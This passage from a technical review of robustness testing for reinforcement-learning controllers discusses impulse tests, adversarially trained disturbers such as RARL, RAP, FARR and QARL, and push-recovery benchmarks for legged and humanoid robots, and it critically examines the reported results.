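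Smaller test suites now also include impulses alongside other changes. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) adds a disturbance of 0.15 or 0.30 to the command at step 50 to test recovery from a local error, and alters mass and friction to test lasting changes. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) suddenly changes the machine's velocity once or twice per run, at random times.

### What recovery from a push predicts

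Recovery from pushes seems most informative about how well a controller handles changed masses and lengths. The supplement by Glossop and colleagues lists errors for 20 versions of the cart-pole controllers, both under random taps and with all lengths and masses multiplied by 1.5. The correlation between the two errors is about 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It rises to 0.96 without the seven versions that were inaccurate even when undisturbed.

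This correlation is encouraging, but the 20 versions come from only six algorithms, and the taps appear to be random forces redrawn throughout the run, not single impulses. One comparison in the RLAC and LAC papers also conflicts with it, since SAC beat LQR on most changed cart-poles but lost to LQR after a single push. The correlation probably arises because taps and a longer pole both cause large, fast leans, so a policy that handles these well does better in both tests.

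The same supplement shows no such relationship for noisy commands. Across the nine versions tested with both taps and strong command noise, the correlation between the two errors is about −0.4. Plain PPO had an error of 0.26 with the noisy commands but 20.1 with the taps.

Sensor faults need their own tests because a push changes the true state but leaves the controller's readings correct. With a faulty sensor, a controller that reacts strongly to errors may also react strongly to false ones. The fault's duration also matters. A brief false reading barely affected the four policies, but they failed under a continuing one.

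Two controllers that catch the pole equally well after a push could still behave very differently in a steady wind, because the wind tests a different part of the controller. Suppose the command is a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, as in LQR. A push mainly changes the two speeds, so early recovery depends mostly on the weights for cart speed, pole angle and rotation speed. Under a steady force F on the cart, the system can come to rest only where the command equals −F. At rest the pole is upright and both speeds are zero, so the whole command has to come from the cart's position. If the weight on position is k newtons per metre, the cart comes to rest F/k metres from the centre. In a wind of 5 newtons, that is half a metre for a weight of 10 and 5 metres for a weight of 1.

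The cart-pole results fit this account. SAC was among the better algorithms against impulses in the commands, but against steps it did well only at low magnitudes and failed quickly at higher ones.

Wind also reduces the largest push a controller can survive. When a push comes in the same direction as a steady 10-newton wind, a 20-newton motor has to use half its strength against the wind, and the largest recoverable one-step push falls from about 145 newtons to about 97. When Chen and colleagues combined pushes on Hopper with changed friction, mass and motor strength, noisy commands and delays, even the strongest algorithms scored less than half their undisturbed scores, and worse than under any one of the changes alone.

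## Tests in which a trained adversary chooses the force

The pushes in these benchmarks are scheduled or random, so they can miss the moment when a particular policy is weakest. To search for that moment, researchers train an adversary, a second policy that observes the machine's state, applies forces to the machine and earns a reward when the controller does badly.

### The disturber and RARL

Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), took this idea from H-infinity control, which keeps the disturbance gain small. They set up a game between an actor, which commands the motor, and a disturber, which adds an input of its own:

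V = min_u max_w ∫ (z² − γ²w²) dt.

Here z is the error, u the actor's command and w the disturbance. γ, which is not a discount factor here, sets how heavily force is penalized. As in RLAC, the disturber is rewarded for errors and penalized for the force it applies.

The penalty on the disturber's force can't be too small. In the earlier system x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t, a long, steady push of size w produces an error of 10w. At each step the disturber then gains 100w² and loses γ²w² to the penalty. If γ is below 10, pushing harder always increases its net gain, so the game has no solution. If γ is above 10 and the machine starts at its target, the disturber does best by not pushing.

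Morimoto and Doya tested the method on a simulated pendulum. Near upright, where the motion is almost linear, the learned actor and disturber nearly matched those given by H-infinity theory. The disturber's force was proportional to the state, so it acted continuously and grew as the pendulum leaned further, which resembles an error in the model more than a sudden shove.

In a harder task, the actor had to swing the pendulum up from below. It trained with a mass of 1 kilogram and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and it also succeeded with a mass of 3 kilograms and a coefficient of 0.3. According to the pendulum's equation, this change cuts the motor's effect to a third and makes friction's effect ten times as strong. A standard learned controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum but failed on the heavier one.

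Pinto and colleagues brought the idea to larger neural networks and more complex machines in 2017 with RARL. They replaced the price of force with a cap on it. The objective is

max_μ min_ν E[Σ r(s_t, a_t, d_t)],

where μ is the policy, ν the adversary, a_t the policy's command and d_t the adversary's force. The adversary's reward is the policy's reward with the opposite sign. Training alternates between the two:

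1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes in which both act, and update the policy to raise the return.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower the return.
4. Go back to step 2, for 500 rounds on HalfCheetah and Swimmer.

On HalfCheetah, the adversary applies two-dimensional forces to the torso and both feet, six force components in all. On Swimmer, it applies a three-component force to the centre of the body. These forces are harder to counter than the matched joint torques in the LAC tests.

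For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 without an adversary. When tested without any disturbance, the best RARL policy had a return of 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093 for the best of the others. On Swimmer the figures were 354 and 358. RARL policies also did better on HalfCheetah when the torso's mass or the friction changed.

On a cart-pole, the adversary varied the direction of its push in ways that a fixed rule can miss. It pushed a leaning pole further over when the cart stood still, but pushed an upright pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast. The cart then had to speed up further to stay under the pole, and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have recovered by braking.

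### Testing a finished policy

Researchers can use an adversary to train a policy or to test it. A good score against the training adversary is weak evidence of robustness, because that adversary may be poor at finding forces that make the policy fail. To test a finished policy, researchers freeze it and train a new adversary against it. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the machine and the frozen policy together respond to the adversary's forces in a fixed way.

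Pinto and colleagues ran such a test, and RARL's policies did better than the baseline's. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) repeated it with more methods in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, training adversaries against each frozen policy from ten random seeds. Their own method, ROLAH, trains a policy against a group of adversaries and concentrates on the few that do the most harm. The table gives average returns on a normalised scale.

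| Test | No adversary in training | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy commands | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

On HalfCheetah, RARL's policies withstood random noise as well as ROLAH's did, but lost about three quarters of their undisturbed return against a new adversary. They did barely better than policies trained without an adversary. Tests with noise alone would not have revealed this weakness.

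Part of the drop may come from where the disturbance acts, since the noise is added to the commands while the adversary pushes the body. The results also vary a lot. RAP's average of 0.24 on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 0.36, so its lead over RARL there is weak evidence that it is better. ROLAH's lead is larger, but even its policies lost about 40 percent of their return.

### Why a new adversary can win

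Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, explain the weakness with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. Suppose the robot can lean into either wind or take a wide stance, with these illustrative scores:

| | Wind from the north | Wind from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 1 | 0 |
| Lean south | 0 | 1 |
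| Wide stance | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The wide stance has the best worst-case score, but alternating training never finds it. If the adversary blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary then switches to the south, the robot learns to lean south, and so on. If training stops after one of the robot's turns, the robot scores 1 against the adversary it trained with and 0 against a new adversary that blows from the opposite direction.

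Adding randomness to a single adversary doesn't necessarily help. Learned policies usually draw each action from a bell curve, so random gusts from north and south cancel over time, and the robot never has to prepare for a steady wind of unknown direction.

RAP, Vinitsky and colleagues' method, trains several adversaries from different random starting weights and draws one for each episode. If one adversary blows from the north and another from the south, leaning now scores 0.5 on average and the wide stance scores 0.6. Training therefore favours the wide stance, as long as the robot can't tell which adversary it is facing. However, the method doesn't force the adversaries to differ, and relies on their starting weights and chance during training to make them do so.

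To check for this weakness, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained with a single adversary did well against their own but far worse against one from any other run. Policies trained with three adversaries did about equally well against their own and against the others. The researchers acknowledge that this could be because the three adversaries were weaker opponents. Each score was also an average over three adversaries, so it could hide a very poor result against one of them.

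The paper addresses the first concern by showing that RAP's policies also did better on changed machines. With altered friction on individual body parts, HalfCheetah policies trained without an adversary averaged 5,592, compared with 5,664 for those trained with one and 6,406 for those trained with five. On Hopper, robustness peaked at three adversaries and then generally declined, possibly because each adversary had fewer episodes to learn from.

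A swapped adversary is easier to withstand than one newly trained against the policy being tested, because it learned to exploit a different policy. This may be why RAP looks strong in the swap test and much weaker on HalfCheetah in the results of Dong and colleagues. The disturbances also differ between the two studies, since RAP's adversaries add to the commands and those of Dong and colleagues push the body.

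### How strong the adversary may be

An adversary with unlimited force can always make the controller fail. On CartPole, 20 newtons on the cart at every step would be enough, because the adversary could cancel the motor's force. Yet a good controller can recover from a single one-step push of 100 newtons. The force cap for an adversary that pushes at every step therefore has to be much lower than the force used in an impulse test.

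This makes the two kinds of test hard to compare. The adversaries that Han and colleagues used in training could apply at most 5 newtons, if the units match the standard CartPole. Applying 5 newtons for 20 steps delivers the same impulse as applying 100 newtons for one step. But the motor can counter a weak force while it acts, so the policy may never have to recover from the sudden speed that a hard push causes. A policy that withstands every sequence of forces up to 5 newtons could therefore still fail after a single 100-newton push.

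Researchers usually choose a cap for each machine by hand. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, list theirs without units:

| Task | Where the force acts | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | both links | 0.0005 |
| Cart-pole | pole | 0.005 |
| Cheetah, a version of HalfCheetah | feet and torso | 1 |
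| Four-legged robot, running | torso | 10 |
| Four-legged robot, in a maze | whole body, as wind | 600 |

Reddi and colleagues limited the adversary to small forces on sensitive machines because stronger forces made the policy collapse completely. The limits therefore partly reflect how much force the policy could withstand during training and may have little to do with the forces a real machine would meet.

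The cap on the adversary's force is very small for the cart-pole. If it is in newtons and the pole weighs 0.1 kilograms, a lean of about 0.3 degrees would balance a steady force of that size. Such a force could hardly make the task physically impossible, so either the program scales the number before applying it or the policies collapsed because training broke down.

In RAP, each adversary can add up to 0.25 to a command that ranges from −1 to 1. Vinitsky and colleagues clip the command and the disturbance separately before adding them. If they clipped the sum, a policy could cancel some of the adversary's pushes by keeping its commands at the limit.

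A cap can also limit how fast the force changes. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) lets the adversary raise or lower the disturbance by only a bounded amount at each step. This prevents unrealistic jumps but also sudden pushes, so good results against this adversary are only weak evidence of robustness to impulses. The study also tests its lander with disturbances beyond the training range, which helps show whether the policy depends on the chosen cap.

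### Penalising impossible forces

A cap that lets the adversary make the task impossible can ruin training, because the adversary learns to do so and the policy practises only on cases it cannot solve. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a small grid world where the adversary hides a goal. The policy loses 1 point per step until it finds the goal, and 15 points if it steps into lava, which ends the episode. An unrestricted adversary always puts the goal in the lava. The policy then learns to step into the lava at once, because searching elsewhere only loses more points.

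Their remedy, feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), replaces the limit on force with a limit on difficulty. Let θ be the conditions that the adversary chooses. They count as feasible if the best policy for θ can reach a return of at least λ:

F = {θ : max_π U(π, θ) ≥ λ}.

The adversary receives a large penalty for choosing conditions outside F. The designer must decide what level of performance should be achievable, which may be easier than setting a force limit for every part of a complex machine.

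On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary chose the two parameters of a probability distribution from which the simulator drew a horizontal force on the torso at every step. Lanier and colleagues tried three values of λ on each machine and compared worst-case returns over the feasible conditions. FARR did well throughout. Standard adversarial training failed consistently because the adversary kept choosing conditions that no policy could handle. Domain randomisation matched FARR only in some cases.

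FARR takes a lot of computation because it requires estimating how well the best possible policy could do under each set of conditions. For the final evaluation, Lanier and colleagues divided the conditions into an 11-by-11 grid and trained seven policies for each point, or 847 policies for each machine. During training, the method fits a separate policy to every set of conditions the adversary proposes. If that policy learns badly, FARR will wrongly label difficult conditions as impossible and leave them out, which makes the policy being tested look more robust than it is.

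The adversary also cannot time a push for a vulnerable moment, because it sets the distribution of forces for a whole episode. FARR proposes new conditions at random instead of learning which ones to propose, then calculates how often to use each one. The paper lists this random search as a limitation.

### Making the adversary better gradually

Another remedy keeps the force cap and changes how well the adversary uses it. Reddi and colleagues call their algorithm quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL). In state s, the adversary chooses a force d with a probability proportional to

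exp(−J(s, d)/α),

where J is the return that the policy can expect after that force. The number α, called the temperature, controls how carefully the adversary chooses. Suppose one push would leave the policy with a return of 90 and another with 100. At α = 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push only about 1.1 times as often. At α = 1, it picks it about 22,000 times as often.

QARL starts training with a high temperature, so the adversary's forces are close to random. Random forces do less harm than coordinated ones of the same size because they partly cancel. Over 100 steps, pushes of size F in random directions typically add up to about 10F, compared with 100F if they all point the same way. QARL then lowers the temperature, but not so far that the policy's average return falls below a set threshold.

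Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with SAC and several adversarial methods on 15 tasks. The figures are changes relative to SAC. Robustness here means performance without an adversary when physical properties such as mass and friction are changed.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Gradually rising force cap | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

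Reddi and colleagues built the version in the middle row for comparison. It raises the force cap on the same kind of automatic schedule that QARL uses for the temperature. Its poor result suggests that the type of difficulty matters, and that increasing difficulty gradually isn't enough on its own.

In the maze, QARL's four-legged robot learned to anchor one leg against the wind while using the others to move towards the goal. It withstood wind four times as strong as in training. RARL's robot failed to reach the goal even when the wind was only as strong as in training.

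Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, build on QARL and keep its force caps for the cart-pole, Cheetah, Hopper and Walker. They address a different problem, which is that the adversary keeps changing while the policy learns. A critic, the network that predicts future return, soon becomes out of date. UACER trains several critics and uses

Q = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions.

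β starts at about 1, so the policy favours commands for which the critics' estimates differ. This encourages exploration. As training goes on, β falls towards zero and the policy relies on the average estimate.

Wu and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. These are the average returns from five training runs per method:

| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
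| Cart-pole swing-up, sparse reward | 107 | 111 | 335 |
| Walker | 258 | 254 | 342 |
| Hopper | 14 | 9 | 97 |
| Cheetah | 268 | 293 | 313 |

UACER's lead is large on the first three tasks. On Cheetah, it leads QARL by only 20 points, less than either method's reported spread, so that gap could be chance. The paper calls its ± figures standard errors, but RARL's ± figure on the cart-pole is 183, and the standard error of five non-negative returns can't exceed their average, which is 107. The ± figures are probably standard deviations.

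The results also weaken the case for QARL, which did no better than RARL on Walker and Hopper and only slightly better on the cart-pole. Wu and colleagues had an interest in beating QARL, but they used its published code. With only five runs and large variation, the comparison doesn't show whether QARL or RARL is better.

Wu and colleagues leave SAC out of this test because it has no adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), which runs the same kind of test on four tasks, omits it for the same reason. But a policy trained without an adversary can still be tested against one, as the first column of results from Dong and colleagues shows. The results show which adversarial method did best, but without SAC's score, readers can't tell whether any of them did better than ordinary training.

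### Dividing the cost by the force

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, return to the idea of charging the adversary for force. Their algorithm, MMDDPG, trains the policy to minimise and the adversary to maximise

J = (total cost) / (total squared disturbance),

with future terms discounted. If the adversary doubles its force, the denominator quadruples, so the change pays only if the cost more than quadruples. Lee and Lee point out the similarity to the squared disturbance gain in H-infinity control.

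The similarity depends on the starting state. The disturbance gain assumes that the machine starts at its target, where there is no cost without a disturbance. In Lee and Lee's tests, a robot arm has to reach a target or push an object to one, so there is a cost even if nothing disturbs it. Suppose the total cost is c₀ + gw², where c₀ is the undisturbed cost, w the size of the disturbance and g a constant. The ratio is then

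c₀/w² + g,

which grows without limit as w approaches zero. The adversary scores best by hardly pushing at all.

Morimoto and Doya's formula avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty on force, which gives c₀ + (g − γ²)w², so the undisturbed cost c₀ doesn't affect how hard the disturber should push. Lee and Lee suggest adding a positive constant to the cost where necessary to keep it above zero, but that would increase c₀ and strengthen the incentive to push less. Their training does add random noise to the adversary's output, so the policy would still meet some disturbances. This may explain why training is stable, but it would also mean that the adversary contributes less than the design suggests.

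MMDDPG was about as good as RARL at reaching a target, and had the lowest average cost and least variation at pushing an object. Lee and Lee tested it with forces drawn at random for each episode, and with changed joint damping and motor strength. They did not train a new adversary against the finished policies, so the results are evidence of good average performance under random disturbances, not in the worst case. MMDDPG also still needs a cap on the disturbance, which stays between −1 and 1 in one task and between −0.5 and 0.5 in the other.

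### Found failures and failed searches

When an adversary makes a frozen policy fail, the failure proves that at least one force sequence within the cap can defeat that policy. The researcher can record the forces and replay them, and successful runs in other tests don't change the result. The failure is a fault in the policy only if another controller could have survived the same forces. Researchers can test this by training a new policy against the recorded forces. If the new policy survives, the original could have done better.

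A failed search is much weaker evidence. The return against the best adversary found is only an upper limit on the policy's worst-case return, because a better adversary could lower it. The search can stall for the same reasons as any other reinforcement learning run, such as a poor learning rate or too few episodes. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) found that the best settings for an adversary differ from one policy to another, so testing with only a few settings can overestimate robustness. It used 6 to 14 times as many settings as earlier work. Its adversaries falsify the policy's inputs instead of applying forces, but the same difficulty probably arises with both.

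More adversaries help, but it is hard to say how many are enough. Dong and colleagues prove a result for adversaries drawn independently at random. In simplified form, if each draw has a probability p of being nearly as harmful as the worst possible adversary, then finding one with probability 1 − δ takes about

m = ln δ / ln(1 − p)

draws. For a 95 percent chance, that is about 300 draws if p is 1 percent and about 3 million if p is one in a million. Nobody knows p for a neural network with thousands of weights. Training finds harmful adversaries far more efficiently than random draws, but then the formula no longer applies. Another of their theorems concerns adversaries chosen to be clearly different from each other. It gives a minimum size for the group, so it doesn't show that a small group is enough.

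Researchers can test single pushes exhaustively, without training an adversary, by trying every direction at every time step. A CartPole episode has 250 steps and two directions, so there are 500 possible one-step pushes of a given size. Two pushes at different steps give 124,500 combinations. A simulator can run them all from a given starting state. If the policy's random draws are off and it survives every run, this proves that no push of that size and pattern defeats it from that state. An adversary that chooses a direction at every step has 2²⁵⁰ possible sequences, about 10⁷⁵, which is too many to try, so a learned search is the practical choice.

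## Push tests on legged robots in simulation and on hardware

A push on a legged robot, unlike one on CartPole, can come from any side and at any point in the stride, and recovery often depends on placing a foot correctly in time. A fall is a clear sign of failure in simulation, but in the laboratory it can break an expensive machine.

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements and measured how hard a push each policy could take. They pushed the character's pelvis for 0.2 seconds, halfway through the movement, and raised the force by 10 newtons at a time until the character fell.

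| Movement | Largest forward push | Largest sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 440 newtons | 100 newtons |
| Cartwheel | 200 newtons | 470 newtons |
| Run | 720 newtons | 300 newtons |
| Spinning kick | 690 newtons | 600 newtons |
| Walk | 240 newtons | 300 newtons |

The backflip policy withstood pushes that suddenly changed the speed of the character, which weighs about 45 kilograms, by about 2 metres per second forwards but only 0.4 sideways. Peng and colleagues did not push the characters during training, and they suspect that the policies withstand pushes largely because training added random variation to the policies' commands. Each limit applies to a single moment in the movement, and the limit could be very different for a push during landing.

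### Direction and the stride

Zhang, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators*, tested pushes throughout the stride of a simulated Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, running at 3 metres per second. They ran 1,800 trials for each policy. Every 0.01 seconds for half a second, they suddenly changed the velocity of a new group of 36 robots, each in a different direction, 10 degrees apart. A stride took about a quarter of a second, so the 50 push times covered two full strides.

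The study compared seven training set-ups, with ten policies each, over a total of 126,000 trials. The set-ups differed in how they used an oscillator, a kind of clock, for each leg. The policy could observe the oscillators, earn a reward for stepping in time with them, or influence them through the force on each foot. Policies trained with all three features failed least often, and rewarding the policy for stepping in time with the oscillators made more difference than letting it observe them.

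Zhang and colleagues also examined local stability, which concerns how small deviations from the gait shrink. They found no significant differences between the policies, even though failure rates after hard pushes differed. This makes sense because a hard push moves the robot too far from its gait for local stability to apply.

In *Learning a Control Policy for Fall Prevention on an Assistive Walking Device*, Kumar, Ha and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of timing more directly. They simulated an adult wearing a motorised hip exoskeleton and pushed the person for 0.04 seconds at four points while the left leg was swinging forward. For each point they mapped the stability region, the set of push sizes and directions after which the person returned to a steady walk. The region was largest for pushes 30 percent of the way through the swing and smallest at 90 percent, just before the heel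 landed. The difference was about 28 percent, possibly because a late push leaves little time to move the foot.

The region barely extended to pushes to the right. The person was standing on the right leg, so the left leg would probably have had to cross over to prevent a fall.

A learned recovery policy for an exoskeleton enlarged the stability region by 35 percent. That percentage measures area on a map of forces, so the gain in force is smaller. If the region grew equally in every direction, the wearer could withstand pushes about 16 percent stronger.

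### Average success rates over a range of forces

In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025) pushed a simulated four-legged robot with a force of 50 to 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds, at a random angle and a random time within a one-second window. They plotted each push by its size and angle and fitted a boundary between recoveries and falls. All the policies they tested withstood pushes along the walking direction better than pushes from the side.

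The study compared policies with fixed joint stiffness to policies that adjust it as the robot walks. Stiffness is how strongly a motor pulls a joint towards its target position. Each published success rate covers all pushes up to a given force, so the easier pushes raise it. If the forces were evenly spread, the success rate for the hardest pushes alone is much lower.

| Pushes | Stiffness set for each joint | Stiffness set for each leg | Fixed, low | Fixed, high |
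|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 200 newtons | 96% | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| 50 to 300 newtons | 90% | 86% | 83% | 82% |
| 250 to 300 newtons (calculated) | 78% | 59% | 56% | 49% |

The ranking also depends on the range of push forces tested. The policy that set each joint's stiffness separately ranked next to last for pushes up to 200 newtons but clearly first for pushes up to 300 newtons. However, it followed speed commands least accurately, so Spoljaric and colleagues chose the policy with one stiffness per leg for their further tests.

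### An impulse threshold for a humanoid

Lee, Lee and colleagues (July 2026) summarised push recovery in *ADP* with a single threshold, J₈₀, the largest impulse for which the success rate, averaged over directions, stays above 80 percent. They pushed a small simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, forwards, backwards, left and right. The pushes instantly changed the robot's velocity by amounts from 1.5 to 4.5 metres per second, in steps of 0.5. For a 33-kilogram robot, each step adds 16.5 newton-seconds of impulse.

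The proposed method, adversarial dynamics priors (ADP), rewards the policy when its momentum, foot forces and foot contacts resemble those in a set of calculated walking motions. The strongest baseline, adversarial motion priors (AMP), rewards similar joint positions and speeds instead. A third method uses the same quantities as ADP with a simpler reward, and "vanilla" reinforcement learning uses no reference motions. The last three columns give results for pushes of 99 newton-seconds.

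| Method | J₈₀ (newton-seconds) | Success rate | Recovery time (seconds) | Speed error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 49.5 | 5.5% | 10.52 | 2.89 |
| Simpler reward | 66.0 | 14.1% | 9.73 | 2.68 |
| AMP | 99.0 | 73.4% | 4.76 | 1.30 |
| ADP | 115.5 | 91.4% | 2.48 | 0.84 |

ADP's threshold is 16.7 percent higher than AMP's, but that is only one step of the sweep. AMP's threshold also conflicts with its 73.4 percent success rate at 99 newton-seconds. That rate should put its threshold below 99, which would make ADP's lead larger. The sweep may have used separate trials in which AMP happened to do better. The threshold for vanilla reinforcement learning is the lowest impulse tested, so its true threshold may be lower.

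The gap in success rate is stronger evidence. The published rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, which suggests 32 trials in each direction, with 117 recoveries for ADP and 94 for AMP. However, Lee and colleagues used the same 99-newton-second push to choose one of ADP's main settings, the number of time steps it compares at once. The success rate was 91.4 percent with 8 steps, 49.2 percent with 4, and 33.6 percent with 16. A setting chosen for its result on one test tends to do better on that test than on a new one.

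The recovery times include a fixed penalty for every fall, about 11 seconds judging from the table, so they partly reflect the success rates. Without the falls, average recovery takes about 1.7 seconds for ADP and 2.5 seconds for AMP. This is a reduction of about a third, compared with the 47.9 percent that the paper reports.

Averaging over directions can also hide a weakness. A robot that recovers from all pushes from three directions but only 20 percent of pushes from the fourth averages 80 percent. Also reporting the threshold for the worst direction would reveal this.

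These figures all come from simulation. Lee and colleagues also ran ADP and AMP on a real G1, pushed it by hand, and compared the two in a video. They describe these trials as a qualitative check that the policy works on the robot. They report no measured threshold or success rate from them, so the 115.5 newton-seconds applies only to the simulated G1.

### Different pushes and definitions of recovery

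*RecoverFormer* (2026) also tests a policy on a simulated G1, applying forces of 50 to 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds in eight directions, with 200 episodes per force. The robot always recovered from pushes of up to 100 newtons and recovered more than 68 percent of the time at 250 to 300 newtons. Because the pushes are so short, even the 300-newton force delivers only 30 newton-seconds, less than a third of the impulse in the ADP comparison.

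The two results still don't show that ADP is more robust. A force on the torso both moves and tips the robot. If a simulator instead changes the velocity of the robot's base but not its joint speeds, every part of the body, including a planted foot, jumps to the new speed. The body starts to rotate only when the foot grips again.

*P-BFM* (2026) tests a humanoid by pushing its pelvis with a force of 50 to 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds while it follows a reference motion. The robot counts as recovered if it regains its heading and horizontal speed within 3 or 5 seconds. The paper warns against treating the result as a general rate of recovery from falls.

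| Study | Range of impulses (newton-seconds) | Requirement for success |
|---|---|---|
| Spoljaric and colleagues | 5 to 30 | keep walking without a fall |
| *RecoverFormer* | 5 to 30 | tilt less than 45 degrees and stand steadily within 10 seconds |
| *P-BFM* | 10 to 40 | regain heading and speed within 3 or 5 seconds |
| Lee and colleagues | 49.5 to 148.5 | no fall |

Even with a shared definition, a success rate can hide differences in how robots recover. *Hold Before You Step* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) compared its controller with a baseline, both model-based, on a simulated G1 in 80 matched runs. The robot recovered in 65 runs with the paper's controller and 62 with the baseline. But it took 117 steps with the paper's controller and 228 with the baseline, and it kept both feet in place in 30 runs with the paper's controller and in none with the baseline. For a robot holding a tool at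 a workbench, stepping less could matter more than three extra recoveries.

### Training with random pushes and a learned disturber

Many legged robots now train with random pushes, which expose the policy to states that ordinary walking rarely reaches. Kumar and colleagues varied the timing of their pushes and applied up to 800 newtons to a simulated person's pelvis for 0.05 seconds, enough to change the walking speed by about 0.5 metres per second. During training, Spoljaric and colleagues pushed their robot every 6 seconds with forces of 50 to 150 newtons and impulses of 8 to 15 newton-seconds. Their hardest test pushes delivered twice the largest training impulse.

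The force is hard to choose because strong pushes early in training can stop the policy from learning to walk, and weak pushes later teach it little. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a disturber like RLAC's, which sets a force of up to 100 newtons on a four-legged robot's body.

The policy has to satisfy an extra condition based on H-infinity control:

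E[η‖d‖ − C + V(s) − V(s′)] > 0.

Here d is the force, C the cost of the current step, V the predicted future cost, and s and s′ the states before and after the step. The constant η limits the cost per unit of force. The policy may briefly exceed the limit if its step leads to a state with lower predicted future cost. As in the RLAC theorem, the two V terms cancel over a long run, so the condition guarantees little about recovery from a single push. The paper's theorem also requires a similar condition to hold at every state the policy visits in the long run, but training checks only an average.

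Long and colleagues compared four policies in simulation. One trained with both the disturber and the condition, two each trained with only one of these, and the baseline trained with random forces that gradually rose to 100 newtons. The team repeated each test 32 times on stairs, slopes and uneven ground.

- Under continuous random forces of up to 100 newtons, the full method followed its speed command about as well as the baseline or better. The policy trained with a disturber but without the condition failed immediately.
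- Under a force of 150 newtons for 0.5 seconds, repeated every 4 seconds, the full method followed the command more closely than the others, especially on stairs and uneven ground. Each push delivered 75 newton-seconds.
- Against a new disturber trained for each frozen policy, the other three policies failed at the first attack. The full method withstood many attacks.

The last test somewhat favours the full method, because the new disturbers were trained in the same way as the one used to train it and so probably applied similar disturbances. The comparison also uses one policy per method, so the 32 repetitions don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

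In a harder task, the robot walked on its hind legs. Training used forces of up to 50 newtons, and the test applied pushes of 100 to 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds every 5 seconds. The policy trained with the disturber fell much less often than the baseline, whether the pushes came along the robot's direction of travel or from the side.

Long and colleagues then ran their policies on two real robots. A Unitree Aliengo crossed stairs and slippery ground and withstood kicks and pulls on its body and legs. A Unitree A1 stayed up on its hind legs when people pushed it and heavy objects hit it. The paper gives no measured forces or trial counts for these demonstrations, and the researchers did not test a baseline under the same pushes on hardware. The demonstrations show that the policies can work on real robots, but the evidence that the disturber improves recovery comes from simulation.

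### Pushing real robots

Most hardware push tests are similarly informal. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a four-legged robot with a learned policy stumbled but stayed up after all three kicks. The change in its speed gave only a rough estimate of the force. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) tests forces of up to 500 newtons in simulation, but reports only that the real humanoid withstood pushes by hand. *Robust Feedback Motion Policy Design Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides a useful measurement by recording the joint motions of Digit, a two-legged robot, before, during and after a sideways push. The motions return to their regular cycle.

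In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) used a machine from crash-injury research to hit a physical Digit robot, instead of pushing or kicking it themselves. The machine used compressed air to drive a 6.4-kilogram impactor into the robot's front as it walked in place. They tested the manufacturer's controller, a model-based controller, and a partly learned one in which a trained policy set targets for a conventional controller.

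Weng and colleagues delivered 36 impacts in total, raising the air pressure gradually. To protect the robot, they stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. The partly learned controller therefore received only 9 impacts, compared with 13 and 14 for the others. The model-based controller withstood the highest impactor momentum, 26.4 newton-seconds, which is close to the average reported for straight punches by Olympic boxers.

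The partly learned controller recovered from an impact at 3.214 metres per second and fell at 3.216. The manufacturer's controller fell at 3.89 and recovered at 4.23. Weng and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but a likely explanation is that the impacts came at different points in the stride. These results also cast doubt on any threshold found by increasing the force until the first fall, as in DeepMimic, because a push at an unlucky moment would end the search even if the robot could usually withstand harder pushes.

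Weng and colleagues argue that researchers should report the impactor's momentum instead of its force. The force depends on how long the contact lasts, and the contact depends partly on how the robot moves. Momentum is fairer because the machine sets it before contact. It is still not quite the impulse that the robot receives, which is

J = m(v_before − v_after),

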